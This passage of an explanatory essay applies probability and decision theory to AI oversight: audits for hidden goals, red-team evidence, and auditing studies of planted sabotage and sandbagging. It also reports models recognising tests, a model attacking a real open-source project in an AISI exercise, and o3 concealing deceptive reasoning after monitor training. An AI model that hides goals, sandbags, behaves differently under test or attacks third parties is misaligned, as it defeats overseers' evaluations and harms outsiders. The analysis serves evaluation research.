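Out of 1,000 such models, the audit would flag 80, of which 45 do what is intended, 27 cut corners and 8 hide a goal. A flag multiplies the odds of a hidden goal against the intended objective by 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, but this only raises them from 1:90 to 16:90. The intended objective is still the most likely, so an overseer who acted on that alone would release the flagged model broadly. But at these probabilities broad release is worth about −961 and restricted release about −10, so the overseer should withhold the model.

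A clean result multiplies the same odds by 0.20 ÷ 0.95 = 0.21, which lowers the probability of a hidden goal to 0.22%. The result also makes corner-cutting less likely, which puts the tipping point at 0.34%. Because the probability of a hidden goal is now below the tipping point, broad release becomes the best choice. If the audit caught fewer than about 69% of hidden goals, a clean result would not be enough to justify broad release.

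The audit's sensitivity mostly determines how much a clean result should lower the probability of a hidden goal, and its false alarm rate mostly determines how much a flag should raise it. If the audit caught 90% of hidden goals instead of 80%, a clean result would lower the probability to 0.11%, but a flag would raise it only to 11%. If false alarms on well-behaved systems fell from 5% to 1%, a flag would raise it to 18%, and a clean result would lower it by almost the same amount as before.

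### What a clean record proves

Developers also test models by sending them hundreds of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. This is one form of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence such a test provides when none of the answers is harmful.

Kaur compares a dangerous model, which gives harmful answers at a rate p, with an acceptable one, which gives them at a fraction r of that rate. If the n trials are independent, a clean record has the likelihood ratio

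[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

With r = 0.5 and 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, a clean record multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.07 if a dangerous model gives one harmful answer in 100, by 0.77 if it gives one in 1,000, and by 0.97 if it gives one in 10,000. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety when harmful answers are rarer. A model that gives one harmful answer in 1,000 would produce a clean record on AdvBench 59% of the time.

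A bad result can also be weaker evidence of danger than it looks. If the dangerous model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 100, it should give about five in a test of 520 prompts, while the acceptable model should give about two or three. Seeing exactly one therefore favours the acceptable model, because that result is nearly 7 times as likely from it as from the dangerous model.

To find out how many trials are enough, the overseer first needs a target. Let L be the loss ratio, which is the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and let O be the odds before testing that the model is dangerous. Release is the better choice once the odds have fallen to 1 ÷ L, so the clean record needs a likelihood ratio no higher than

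τ = 1 ÷ (L × O).

Solving for n gives the number of clean trials:

n ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)], or roughly −ln τ ÷ (p × (1 − r)).

With a loss ratio of 100 and even odds, τ is 0.01. The developer then needs 915 clean trials if a dangerous model gives one harmful answer in 100, 9,204 if it gives one in 1,000, and 92,097 if it gives one in 10,000. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. If a developer can run at most 100,000 trials and the harm is rarer than about one in 72,000, a clean record can't halve the odds that the model is dangerous, and the case for safety has to rest on other evidence.

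All these figures compare a dangerous model with one that gives harmful answers half as often. Telling the dangerous model apart from one that never gives a harmful answer takes about half as many trials, 459 instead of 915.

The prior odds matter even more. An overseer who starts with a 1% probability that the model is dangerous, instead of 50%, has a τ of 0.99 and needs two clean trials instead of 915. This is correct, because with a loss ratio of 100 and a 1% probability, the overseer was nearly ready to release the model before any testing. But a developer can skip most of the testing by starting out confident that the model is safe, so anyone reading the result should ask what that confidence was based on.

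The rule also works for the audit. In the running case, broadly releasing a model with a hidden goal instead of restricting it loses 9,500 units, and needlessly restricting a good model loses 40, so the loss ratio is about 238. With prior odds of 1 to 90, τ is 0.38 if the overseer ignores corner-cutting. The clean audit's 0.21 is below that threshold.

A clean test record is evidence only about the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared two test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real users and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. This difference may not matter for deliberate attacks, which ordinary users' questions don't represent, but no public collection of real attacks is large enough to check.

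### Why attack success is the wrong score

Red teams often report their attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer. To interpret a result, the overseer also needs to know how often the same procedure succeeds against an acceptable model. The rates below are Kaur's illustrations, and in every row the attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models.

| Success against acceptable models | A failed attack multiplies the odds of danger by | A successful attack multiplies them by |
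|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 85% | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence about which kind is being tested. Five failures of the attack in the middle row are slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the attack in the top row. If a dangerous model gives one harmful answer in 1,000, one failure of the top-row attack is as strong evidence as about 4,400 prompts that draw no harmful answer. Using attacks that distinguish well between the two kinds of model is therefore a much more efficient way to get evidence than adding prompts.

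To measure the success rate against dangerous models, testers need a reference model known to have the fault. Laboratories often build one, but Kaur finds that they almost never publish the resulting rate. The rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, because somebody must first establish that a model is acceptable.

### When the trials are not independent

The formulas multiply one likelihood ratio per trial, which is correct only if the trials are independent. Test prompts usually come in families, with many rewordings of one idea, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A developer who ran 915 such prompts would have about as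 much evidence as 269 independent prompts provide, and would need about 3,100 to match 915 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but this kind of dependence always makes a clean record weaker evidence.

If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, that is one trial. Kaur considers counting each message as a separate trial the most likely way for evaluators to overstate their results.

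Repeated audits of one system can be dependent in a more damaging way. After two clean audits the probability of a hidden goal in the running case is 0.05% if the audits are independent. If the systems that slip through the first always slip through the second, it stays at 0.22%. More generally, let g be the chance that a system with a hidden goal recognises every test of a certain kind and behaves well in all of them, and let s be the chance that a single test catches it otherwise. The chance that it passes n tests is

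g + (1 − g) × (1 − s)ⁿ.

The likelihood ratio never falls below g, however many tests come back clean. If g is 10%, the hidden goal's probability in the running case can't fall below about 0.1%. To lower it further, the overseer needs a different kind of evidence.

### How often auditors find planted objectives

The 80% and 5% in the running case are invented. To measure such rates, researchers plant an objective in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early test like this in 2025, using a model they had trained to exploit its reward and hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

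*AuditBench* tests auditing methods on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The models deny the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions each model and makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best added tool, which uses a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the results give hit rates but no false-alarm rate.

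*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models that the red team had designed to look suspicious. Two of the five models sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately did worse on tests than they could. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had missed one sandbagger and flagged all three innocent models, so they had classified only one of the five correctly. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly.

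Anthropic did much better with easier targets in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran a shortened version of the company's release audit on five models. Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it, and two had not. One researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had found incriminating conversations with the other two, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid them.

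Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had a human researcher stand in for a disloyal AI and carry out safety experiments, sabotaging some of them. In 104 audits of up to 90 minutes, auditors with AI assistance flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged records and 17 of 49 honest ones. A stricter or laxer standard didn't help much. Flagging every record that auditors gave at least a 30% chance of sabotage would have caught 82% of the sabotaged records, but also flagged 73% of the honest ones. The best AI auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably did better than the humans, although the difference in telling sabotaged from honest work could be due to chance.

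*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests a statistical check for planted underperformance. The check compares a model's pattern of answers with those of 171 genuine models and is set to wrongly flag 10% of them. It caught 80 to 100% of runs with two kinds of planted fault, but only 18 to 70% with a third.

The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result. For the two games with five models each, the ratio is calculated on the assumption that every hit rate and false-alarm rate was equally likely beforehand. The same assumption gave a mean breach rate of 1/12 after ten tests without a breach.

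| | Planted faults caught | False alarms | A clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.27 |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, easier faults | 80–100% | 10% | 0–0.22 |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, harder fault | 18–70% | 10% | 0.33–0.91 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58% | not measured | 0.42 at best |
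| Shenoy and colleagues, human auditors | 30 of 55 | 17 of 49 | 0.70 |
| Taylor and colleagues, before training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 2.5 |

A ratio above 1 would mean that a clean audit made a fault more likely, but with only five models such a ratio is mostly noise. Even a perfect score on five models supports a sensitivity of only about 80% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. In the running case, a clean audit justifies broad release only if the ratio is about 0.33 or lower. Neither *AuditBench*'s best tool nor human auditors of research records have a ratio that low.

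False alarms are an equally serious problem when faults are rare. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of research records were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the records their auditors flagged would be sabotaged. A laboratory that acted on every flag would spend nearly all of that effort on honest records. It might also get used to false alarms and ignore a real one.

### Whether planted objectives resemble real ones

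These hit rates are useful to an overseer only if real hidden objectives are about as hard to find as planted ones. Real ones could be harder or easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, legible part of it, so a fault that develops gradually over ordinary training could be harder to spot. Taylor and colleagues note that their method plants the behaviour directly, without any reasoning that auditors could read, so a real sandbagger that thinks about its strategy might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapts to the auditors.

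How a behaviour is planted matters a great deal. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which learned the behaviours from documents describing them, and 22.2% for the hardest, which learned the same behaviours from example conversations and then got the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about patients' sex, age and race in a medical question-answering model and had an AI auditor investigate 163 versions. (A model organism is a model in which researchers plant a fault to study it.) The training method often damaged the model in other ways, such as by worsening its conversation, and the amount of damage predicted how much auditing tools revealed, though not in a consistent direction. The tools revealed more about versions with the race bias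 when those versions had kept more of their medical skill, but less about versions with the sex bias that had kept more of their conversational skill. These results are correlations, but they make it hard to correct a hit rate measured on planted faults by any simple rule.

An overseer can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose the audit's sensitivity to real hidden goals is equally likely to be 80% or only 20%. By Howard's rule, only the mean sensitivity, 50%, matters for a single audit. A clean result then lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 1% to 0.54%, instead of the 0.22% that 80% sensitivity would give, and the overseer should keep the release restricted. Anthropic's checks before release missed how severe the fault in Claude Mythos 5 was, which is a reason for caution.

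### Systems that recognise tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. An AI system may also be able to recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which is called evaluation awareness. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an early example in which Claude 3.7 planned to give wrong answers, wrote that the situation looked like a test of its ethics, and then answered correctly.

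Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that behavioural tests cannot distinguish between two possible objectives under three assumptions: the evaluator sees behaviour only in a limited set of situations, systems can act on clues that they are being tested, and the two objectives lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere. Every possible test record is then equally probable under both objectives, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and no amount of such testing changes the objectives' relative probabilities.

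The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. An overseer can reasonably ask whether any real system satisfies that assumption, and Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional rather than universal. Tests can still find faults and establish limits on behaviour in the situations they cover. But the theorem rules out treating a long clean record as proof when a system might recognise the tests, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond behaviour.

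Santos-Grueiro also proves that a system can't behave very differently in tests and in use if the clues reveal little about which setting it is in. The probability of any action differs between the two settings by at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information the clues reveal. But this limit is too loose to rule out rare harm. It allows a system to do harm once in 10,000 uses and never in tests when I is as low as 0.000000005, and no tester could show that the clues revealed less than that.

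Kovařík and colleagues show that the conclusions to draw from a test depend heavily on assumptions about awareness. In their example, a company starts with even odds that its coding assistant is misaligned. It runs 1,000 tests on the assistant, releases it if none reveals deliberately insecure code, and then uses it 10,000 times.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Probability of misalignment after a clean record |
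|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves in 1% of tasks, tested or not | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Can't tell tests from use and picks the rate that serves it best | 37% | 27% |
| Always recognises a test | 100% | 50% |

In the middle row, the assistant gains from misbehaving after release but loses everything if the company catches it first. It does best by misbehaving on about one task in 1,000, which produces about ten pieces of insecure code over 10,000 uses. Doubling the number of tests halves this to five, but the assistant still has a 37% chance of passing, so the company learns no more about it from the result.

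The result depends on the system's objectives. By the same formula, an assistant that gains even a tenth as much from complying as from misbehaving would always comply. One that loses as much from complying as it gains from misbehaving would misbehave about half the time, and the tests would almost certainly catch it.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, use a general model to study how testing can catch or restrain a misaligned system. A system has imperfect recall if it can't tell whether a task is real or part of a test. An overseer who commits to a testing procedure in advance can make either effect as reliable as they like by adding tests. Testing can still catch the system without that commitment, or if the system sees clues that partly reveal whether a task is a test. Without commitment, though, testing helps only if the system has imperfect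 recall.

More tests don't always help, though. Kovařík and colleagues describe a case in which the system can count on recognising real use. It may then pass every test, so adding more makes no difference. They warn against reading too much into such simple models, but argue that writing out the game forces evaluators to state assumptions they would otherwise leave hidden.

Testers can at least weaken the clues that a model is being tested. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) explains that automated auditors often have to invent a whole scenario, which can contain inconsistencies that reveal the test. Newer methods have the model continue from the record of a real piece of work.

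### One incident with two explanations

After an incident in July 2026, AISI had to judge how far a model recognised its situation. The institute was testing AI agents on cybersecurity challenges with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. In 122 attempts, there were 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve a challenge by attacking a real open-source project. The institute knows of no real harm.

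The model may have believed that the project and its maintainer were part of a fictional exercise, or it may have given little weight to avoiding harm to strangers when that got in the way of the task. Both possibilities explain the attack equally well, so the attack alone can't shift the odds between them. At first, AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognised that the people were real.

AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this result had a 20% chance if the model had misunderstood and a 90% chance if it gave strangers little weight. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the result lowers the probability of a misunderstanding from 50% to about 18%.

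The 20% figure is based on the assumption that a model which took the exercise for fiction would probably believe the new message, but the model might treat the message as part of the fiction. If this possibility raises the chance of the same result to 50%, the probability of a misunderstanding falls only to 36%. The replay would still favour the more worrying explanation, but much less strongly.

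The replays also covered newer Claude models, which attacked less often and said more often that they were in a test. They may be more careful with strangers, or they may be better at spotting tests. The lower attack rate is about equally probable under either explanation, so it is weak evidence that the newer models are safer. Their remarks about being tested are a reason to give the lower rate less weight.

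### When training spoils the signal

Training can change a signal's likelihood ratio after it has been measured. A model's written reasoning is a useful signal because models often state what they are about to do. Kovařík and colleagues recount that when OpenAI penalised its o3 model for reasoning that showed deception, the model eventually stopped showing signs of deception but kept the bad behaviour.

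Suppose that a monitor reading the written reasoning flags 60% of corner-cutters and 5% of well-behaved systems. The likelihood ratio when it flags nothing is 0.40 ÷ 0.95 = 0.42, which lowers the odds of corner-cutting in the running case from 1 to 10 to about 1 to 24. After the developer trains against the flagged reasoning, the monitor catches only 15% of corner-cutters and still flags 5% of well-behaved systems. The ratio is then 0.85 ÷ 0.95 = 0.89, so the absence of a flag lowers the odds only to about 1 to 11.

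In this example, flags on corner-cutters would fall by three quarters even if the model cut as many corners as before, so a developer who tracked only the number of flags would record a large improvement. An overseer who kept using the old ratio would also be more than twice as confident as the evidence allowed. To use the monitor after such training, the overseer has to measure its sensitivity again on models with known faults.

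## Whether to learn more before deciding

Measuring a monitor's sensitivity again takes staff time, and an audit or a month of supervised use takes more. The result is worth something only if it could change what the overseer does. The overseer can work out beforehand how much the result would be worth and compare that with the staff time needed to get it.

### The value of an answer

Suppose someone offered to tell the overseer the model's true objective x before the release decision. The expected gain from accepting is the value of perfect information:

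value of perfect information = E[maxₐ u(a, x)] − maxₐ E[u(a, x)].

Here maxₐ means the payoff of the best action. In the first term the overseer learns x and then chooses, and in the second the overseer has to choose before learning x.

In the running case, an overseer who knew the objective would release an intended system broadly (+100), restrict a corner-cutter (+20) and withhold a system with a hidden goal (0). The expected value of this plan is 0.90 × 100 + 0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × 0 = 91.8. Restricted release, the best choice without knowing the objective, has an expected value of 50.8. The difference, 41.0, is the value of perfect information, and no audit or trial period can be worth more.

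This overseer gained 65.3 by using the whole distribution instead of the best estimate, which is more than they could gain from learning the truth. An overseer who acts as if the best estimate were certain would also see no reason to run a test.

Most investigations settle only part of the question. If the overseer learns a single fact y, such as whether the model hides a goal, the value is

value of one fact = E[maxₐ E[u(a, x) | y]] − maxₐ E[u(a, x)].

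The inner average uses the probabilities after the answer is known, and the outer average is over the possible answers. For an imperfect test, the test's result z replaces y in the formula, and Bayes' rule gives the probabilities after each result. The cost of the test is then subtracted.

*The Value of Information in War* credits the theory of the value of information to Ronald Howard, who published it in 1966, long before his rule about uncertain probabilities. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had covered much of the same material in a 1961 textbook on statistical decisions.

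### Which fact to learn

According to the formula, the overseer should investigate the possibility of a hidden goal first, even though they think corner-cutting is nine times as likely.

| What the overseer learns | Expected payoff | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | – |
| Whether the model cuts corners | 50.8 | 0 |
| Whether it hides a goal | 85.5 | 34.7 |
| Whether it does what is intended | 90.0 | 39.2 |
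| Its exact objective | 91.8 | 41.0 |

If the overseer learns that the model cuts corners, restricted release is the best choice. If they learn that it doesn't, the probability of a hidden goal rises slightly, to 1.1%, and restricted release is still the best choice. Learning this is therefore worth nothing, because the overseer would do the same thing either way. Learning whether the model has a hidden goal would change the decision, because the overseer would withhold the model if it has one and release it broadly if it doesn't.

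These values can't simply be added. Learning about corner-cutting is worth nothing by itself, but it is worth 41.0 − 34.7 = 6.3 to an overseer who will also learn about hidden goals. If hidden goals are ruled out, the choice between broad and restricted release depends on whether the system cuts corners. An overseer who plans both investigations should start with hidden goals, because the result determines whether the other investigation is worth doing.

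Corner-cutting would be the better question only if the probability of a hidden goal, p, were below about one in 1,600. When p is below the tipping point of 0.32%, the overseer would release the model broadly by default. Learning about corner-cutting is then worth 0.09 × 70 = 6.3, and learning about a hidden goal is worth 10,000p.

Engineers face the same problem. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, describe the choice between three underground sites for Swiss nuclear waste. One criterion is the chance that erosion exposes the waste within a million years. Some geological factors could change that chance considerably without changing which site is best, while a factor with a smaller effect might be more likely to change the choice. Straub and colleagues recommend further research on factors that could change the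 choice. They add that there is no point spending research money on plain randomness, such as the height of the next flood, because study cannot reduce it.

An overseer can often apply this rule without any arithmetic. *Sensitivity measures for decision uncertainty*, from the MUCM toolkit, an online guide for people who work with computer simulations, treats uncertainty about a quantity as irrelevant if the best decision would be the same whatever its value. Before ordering an investigation, the overseer can write down what they would do after each possible finding. If the action is the same in every case, they can skip the investigation and save the money.

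### What the audit is worth

The audit in the running case flags 80% of systems with a hidden goal, 30% of corner-cutters and 5% of intended systems. To work out what the audit is worth, the overseer splits each action's expected payoff into the part from cases where the audit flags the system and the part from cases where it does not.

| | Audit flags the model (8%) | Audit clears it (92%) | Total |
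|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | −76.85 | **62.35** | −14.5 |
| Restricted release | −0.76 | 51.56 | **50.8** |
| Withhold | **0** | 0 | 0 |

Without the audit, the overseer has to pick one row, and the best row total is 50.8. With it, they can pick the best entry in each column, for a total of 0 + 62.35 = 62.35. The audit is worth 62.35 − 50.8 = 11.55 units, so the overseer should run it if it costs less than that.

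Of the audit's value of 11.55, 10.79 comes from releasing a cleared model broadly and only 0.76 from withholding a flagged one. This overseer would have restricted the model without an audit, so the audit mainly gives them a reason to loosen the restrictions. An audit is most useful for stopping dangerous releases, which people usually see as its purpose, when the overseer would otherwise have released the model broadly.

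The same calculation shows which improvement to the audit would be most valuable. Catching 90% of hidden goals instead of 80% would raise the audit's value to 21.55, even though hidden goals are the rarest fault. Catching every corner-cutter instead of 30% of them would raise it only to 15.2, and cutting false alarms on intended systems from 5% to 1% would raise it to 15.15.

The price of the audit has to be in the same units as the payoffs. This is easy when the payoffs are sums of money, as the toolkit notes, and harder when they include harm to people. An overseer who can't convert one to the other can still use the figures to rank tests.

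### When the system recognises the audit

This all depends on the audit flagging 80% of systems with a hidden goal. If such a system recognised the audit, it would behave like an intended one, and the auditors would flag it only 5% of the time. A clean result would then justify only restricted release. A flag would lead to the same decision, because it would mostly mean corner-cutting or a false alarm, so the audit would be worth 0.

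An overseer who doesn't know that the system can recognise the audit does much worse than this. They release the model broadly after a clean result and withhold it after a flag, as they should if the 80% were right. The real expected payoff of that plan is

0.855 × 100 + 0.063 × (−50) + 0.0095 × (−10,000) = −12.65,

where the three probabilities are those of a clean result together with each objective. Without any audit the overseer would have had 50.8. The misplaced trust costs 63.45 units, nearly as much as ignoring the uncertainty altogether.

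The audit is worth nothing if its sensitivity is below about 65%, and less than 0.2 units if it is between about 65% and 69%. Above about 69%, a clean result justifies broad release, and each extra percentage point of sensitivity adds one unit of value.

An overseer who isn't sure whether a hidden-goal system would recognise the audit can average over the two cases. If q is the probability of recognition, the mean sensitivity is 0.80 − 0.75q, which is above 69% only if q is below about 15%. If q is higher, the overseer should keep the release restricted even after a clean result.

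Checking whether the audit works can also be worth more than running it. Suppose the overseer gives the two cases even odds. The mean sensitivity is then 42.5%, so running the audit without checking it is worth nothing. If the overseer could first find out whether it works, half the time they would learn that they had an audit worth 11.55, so the check is worth about 5.8. Trying the audit on models with planted goals is an imperfect check of this kind, since planted goals may be easier to find than real ones.

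### Why free information can't hurt a lone decider

In the audit table, the best entries in each column add up to at least as much as the best row. This holds for any table of numbers. If g(k, j) is the contribution of result k to the expected payoff of action j, then

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j),

because the overseer could always pick the same row in every column. The inequality is strict if no single action is best after every result. The British statistician I. J. Good published this argument in 1967 as a proof that a person should never refuse free evidence. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found a version of it in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) identifies another forerunner in a 1931 paper. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to evidence that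 makes a claim more probable without making it certain, such as an auditor's impression that a reply was evasive.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false". It fails when its assumptions fail, and Skyrms lists several of them. One is that the experiment must not change the thing it measures. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. Tests of AI systems can have this flaw. The agent in AISI's cybersecurity exercise attacked a real software project during the test, and a laboratory that trains a model on its test results changes the model it has just measured.

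The decider must also be certain that they will update correctly and then choose the best action. The overseer who trusts a compromised audit fails this condition, so even a free audit can leave them 63.45 units worse off. A manager who would release the model after any clean result, however weak the test, also fails it. Refusing a weak test may then be better than letting it become an excuse for release.

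The theorem also assumes that a person assigns one exact probability to each possibility. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem can fail for people whose beliefs are imprecise.

### Why it can hurt when others react

Good's proof treats the model as a fixed fact, but developers, rival companies and capable AI systems can all change their behaviour because they know what the overseer will learn.

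Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, use the example of two firms that make the same product. Production costs nothing, and the price is 120 minus the firms' total output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 40 units and earns 1,600. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, the first firm makes 60, knowing that the second will then do best by making 30. The second firm earns 900 instead of 1,600. It would like to threaten to make 40 whatever it sees, but once the first firm has made 60, carrying out the threat would lower the second firm's profit, so the first firm has no reason to believe it.

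A regulator can be hurt in the same way. Suppose the developer in the running case earns 30 from broad release, 10 from restricted release and nothing if the regulator withholds the model. The developer can do safety work, at a cost of 10, that removes any chance of a hidden goal, and the regulator can see whether it has done the work. Without an audit, the regulator releases the model broadly if the developer has done the work and restricts it otherwise. The developer does the work, because it then earns 30 − 10 = 20 instead of the 10 it would earn from restricted release, and the regulator gets 86.5.

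If the regulator gets a free audit, a developer that skips the safety work has a 92% chance of a clean result and broad release, for an expected payoff of 27.6. Doing the work brings the developer at most 20, so it skips the work, and the regulator's expected payoff falls from 86.5 to 62.35. The regulator could threaten to restrict the model even after a clean result, but the developer wouldn't believe the threat, because broad release would then be the regulator's better choice. The regulator can avoid this problem by making the safety work a legal condition of release that it can't drop later.

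Questioning a system that chooses its answers carries a similar risk. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) studies games in which an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then acts. In one game, the receiver assigns probability μ to one of two possibilities, and its payoff is 2 − 3μ if μ is below one half and 2μ otherwise. A receiver who starts at one half therefore expects a payoff of 1. Suppose a free test beforehand would lower μ to 0.45 two times in three and raise it to 0.6 one time in three. The payoffs would be 0.65 and 1.2, for an average of 0.83. The payoff jumps at one half because the sender behaves differently on the two sides, and the test can move μ just below one half, where the payoff is lower.

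In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave a well-known example that involves no deception. In a version adapted to AI, a hundred hospitals each have a 1% chance that their agent will cause a ruinous failure, and they agree to share the loss. If a public test showed which agent would fail, but too late to fix it, the other 99 hospitals would have no reason to share. Beforehand, all hundred might have preferred that nobody run the test.

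Good's result still holds when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, report that more information can't hurt a player in such games. Oversight is rarely zero-sum. A developer and a regulator both benefit from a good model, and even a system with a hidden goal may share many of the overseer's aims. Bertschinger and colleagues found by simulation that when the second firm sees the first one's output through a noisy channel, a slightly clearer view helps the second firm at some noise levels and hurts it at others. An overseer therefore can't rely on a general rule, and has to ask who will know about the test and what they will do differently.

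### When to stop testing

Suppose the overseer can repeat the audit as often as they like, paying for each one, and the results are independent. The table shows what one more audit is worth at each stage.

| Results so far | Best action now | Value of one more audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Restrict | 11.55 |
| One clean | Release broadly | 16.1 |
| One flag | Withhold | 26.8 |
| Two clean | Release broadly | 2.7 |
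| One of each | Restrict | 6.3 |
| Two flags | Withhold | 0 |

The second audit is worth more than the first. After one clean result, the overseer releases the model broadly, even though there is still a 0.22% chance that it has a hidden goal. That chance carries an expected loss of about 22 units, and a second audit would prevent four-fifths of that loss.

Suppose each audit costs 13. An overseer who considers one audit at a time will reject the first, because it is worth only 11.55. But two audits together are worth 28.5 and cost 26, so the overseer should buy both and then stop, whatever the results. The overseer has to value the whole testing plan for the same reason the company deciding whether to publish a model's weights had to compare whole plans.

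In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out the general form of such a rule for choosing between two hypotheses. The tester continues while the odds stay between a lower and an upper limit, and stops when they cross either one. The limits move closer together as tests become more expensive. Compared with running a fixed number of tests, this rule uses fewer on easy cases and more on doubtful ones.

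The table assumes that the audits are independent. If a hidden-goal system would get the same result on every audit, a second audit after a clean result is worth nothing. After a flag, it is still worth about 41.6, because it can clear a well-behaved model that the first audit flagged by mistake. So an overseer with only one kind of audit should repeat it on the models that failed and look for a different kind of evidence about the models that passed.

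### The cost of delay

Delay is often the biggest drawback of a test. Suppose the model will be useful for a year, with its benefits and harms building up evenly over that time. An overseer who withholds it during a t-week audit gets (1 − t/52) × 62.35, which is more than 50.8 only if the audit takes less than about 9.6 weeks, so a 12-week audit would not be worth waiting for even if it were free.

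The overseer can avoid most of this loss by restricting the release while the audit runs. With a 12-week audit, they would then expect 59.7 over the year, 8.9 more than with no audit. But if a hidden goal would cause damage in the first few days of restricted use, the audit would come too late to prevent it. A supervised release that can be stopped is still often better than withholding the system until the audit ends.

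Waiting for better methods raises the same problem on a larger scale. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, argues that research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature, and that tolerating high risks in the meantime would be a mistake. He also thinks detailed regulation could be badly designed if it comes too early. He suggests that companies adopt rough safety commitments now and keep revising them, much as they release early versions of their products. These commitments will often be poorly justified, but he wants critics to focus less on that and more on how often companies revise them and whether they settle the questions they have listed as open. A rough rule lets an overseer act while information is still arriving, but its value depends on the overseer's willingness to change it.

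### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic also accepts a delay to gain time when it waits 14 days before using a new model for research on its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company chose a much shorter period than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended. The wait should keep a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, at a time when, according to the evaluation group METR, AI help has nearly doubled the speed at which Anthropic's models improve.

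The wait can slow progress and give people time to observe the model. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these are the middle values of very wide distributions.

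The second effect depends on how quickly faults appear. Suppose a fault shows itself on average once in 30 days of ordinary use. The chance of seeing it is 37% in 14 days, 86% in 60 days and 95% in 90 days. If the overseer in the running case waited instead of using the audit, with the same false-alarm rates, 14 uneventful days would not justify broad release. Reaching the 69% threshold would take about 35. These figures are invented, and letting a model do research has different payoffs from releasing it, but the calculation shows why how long to wait should depend on how rare the feared behaviour is.

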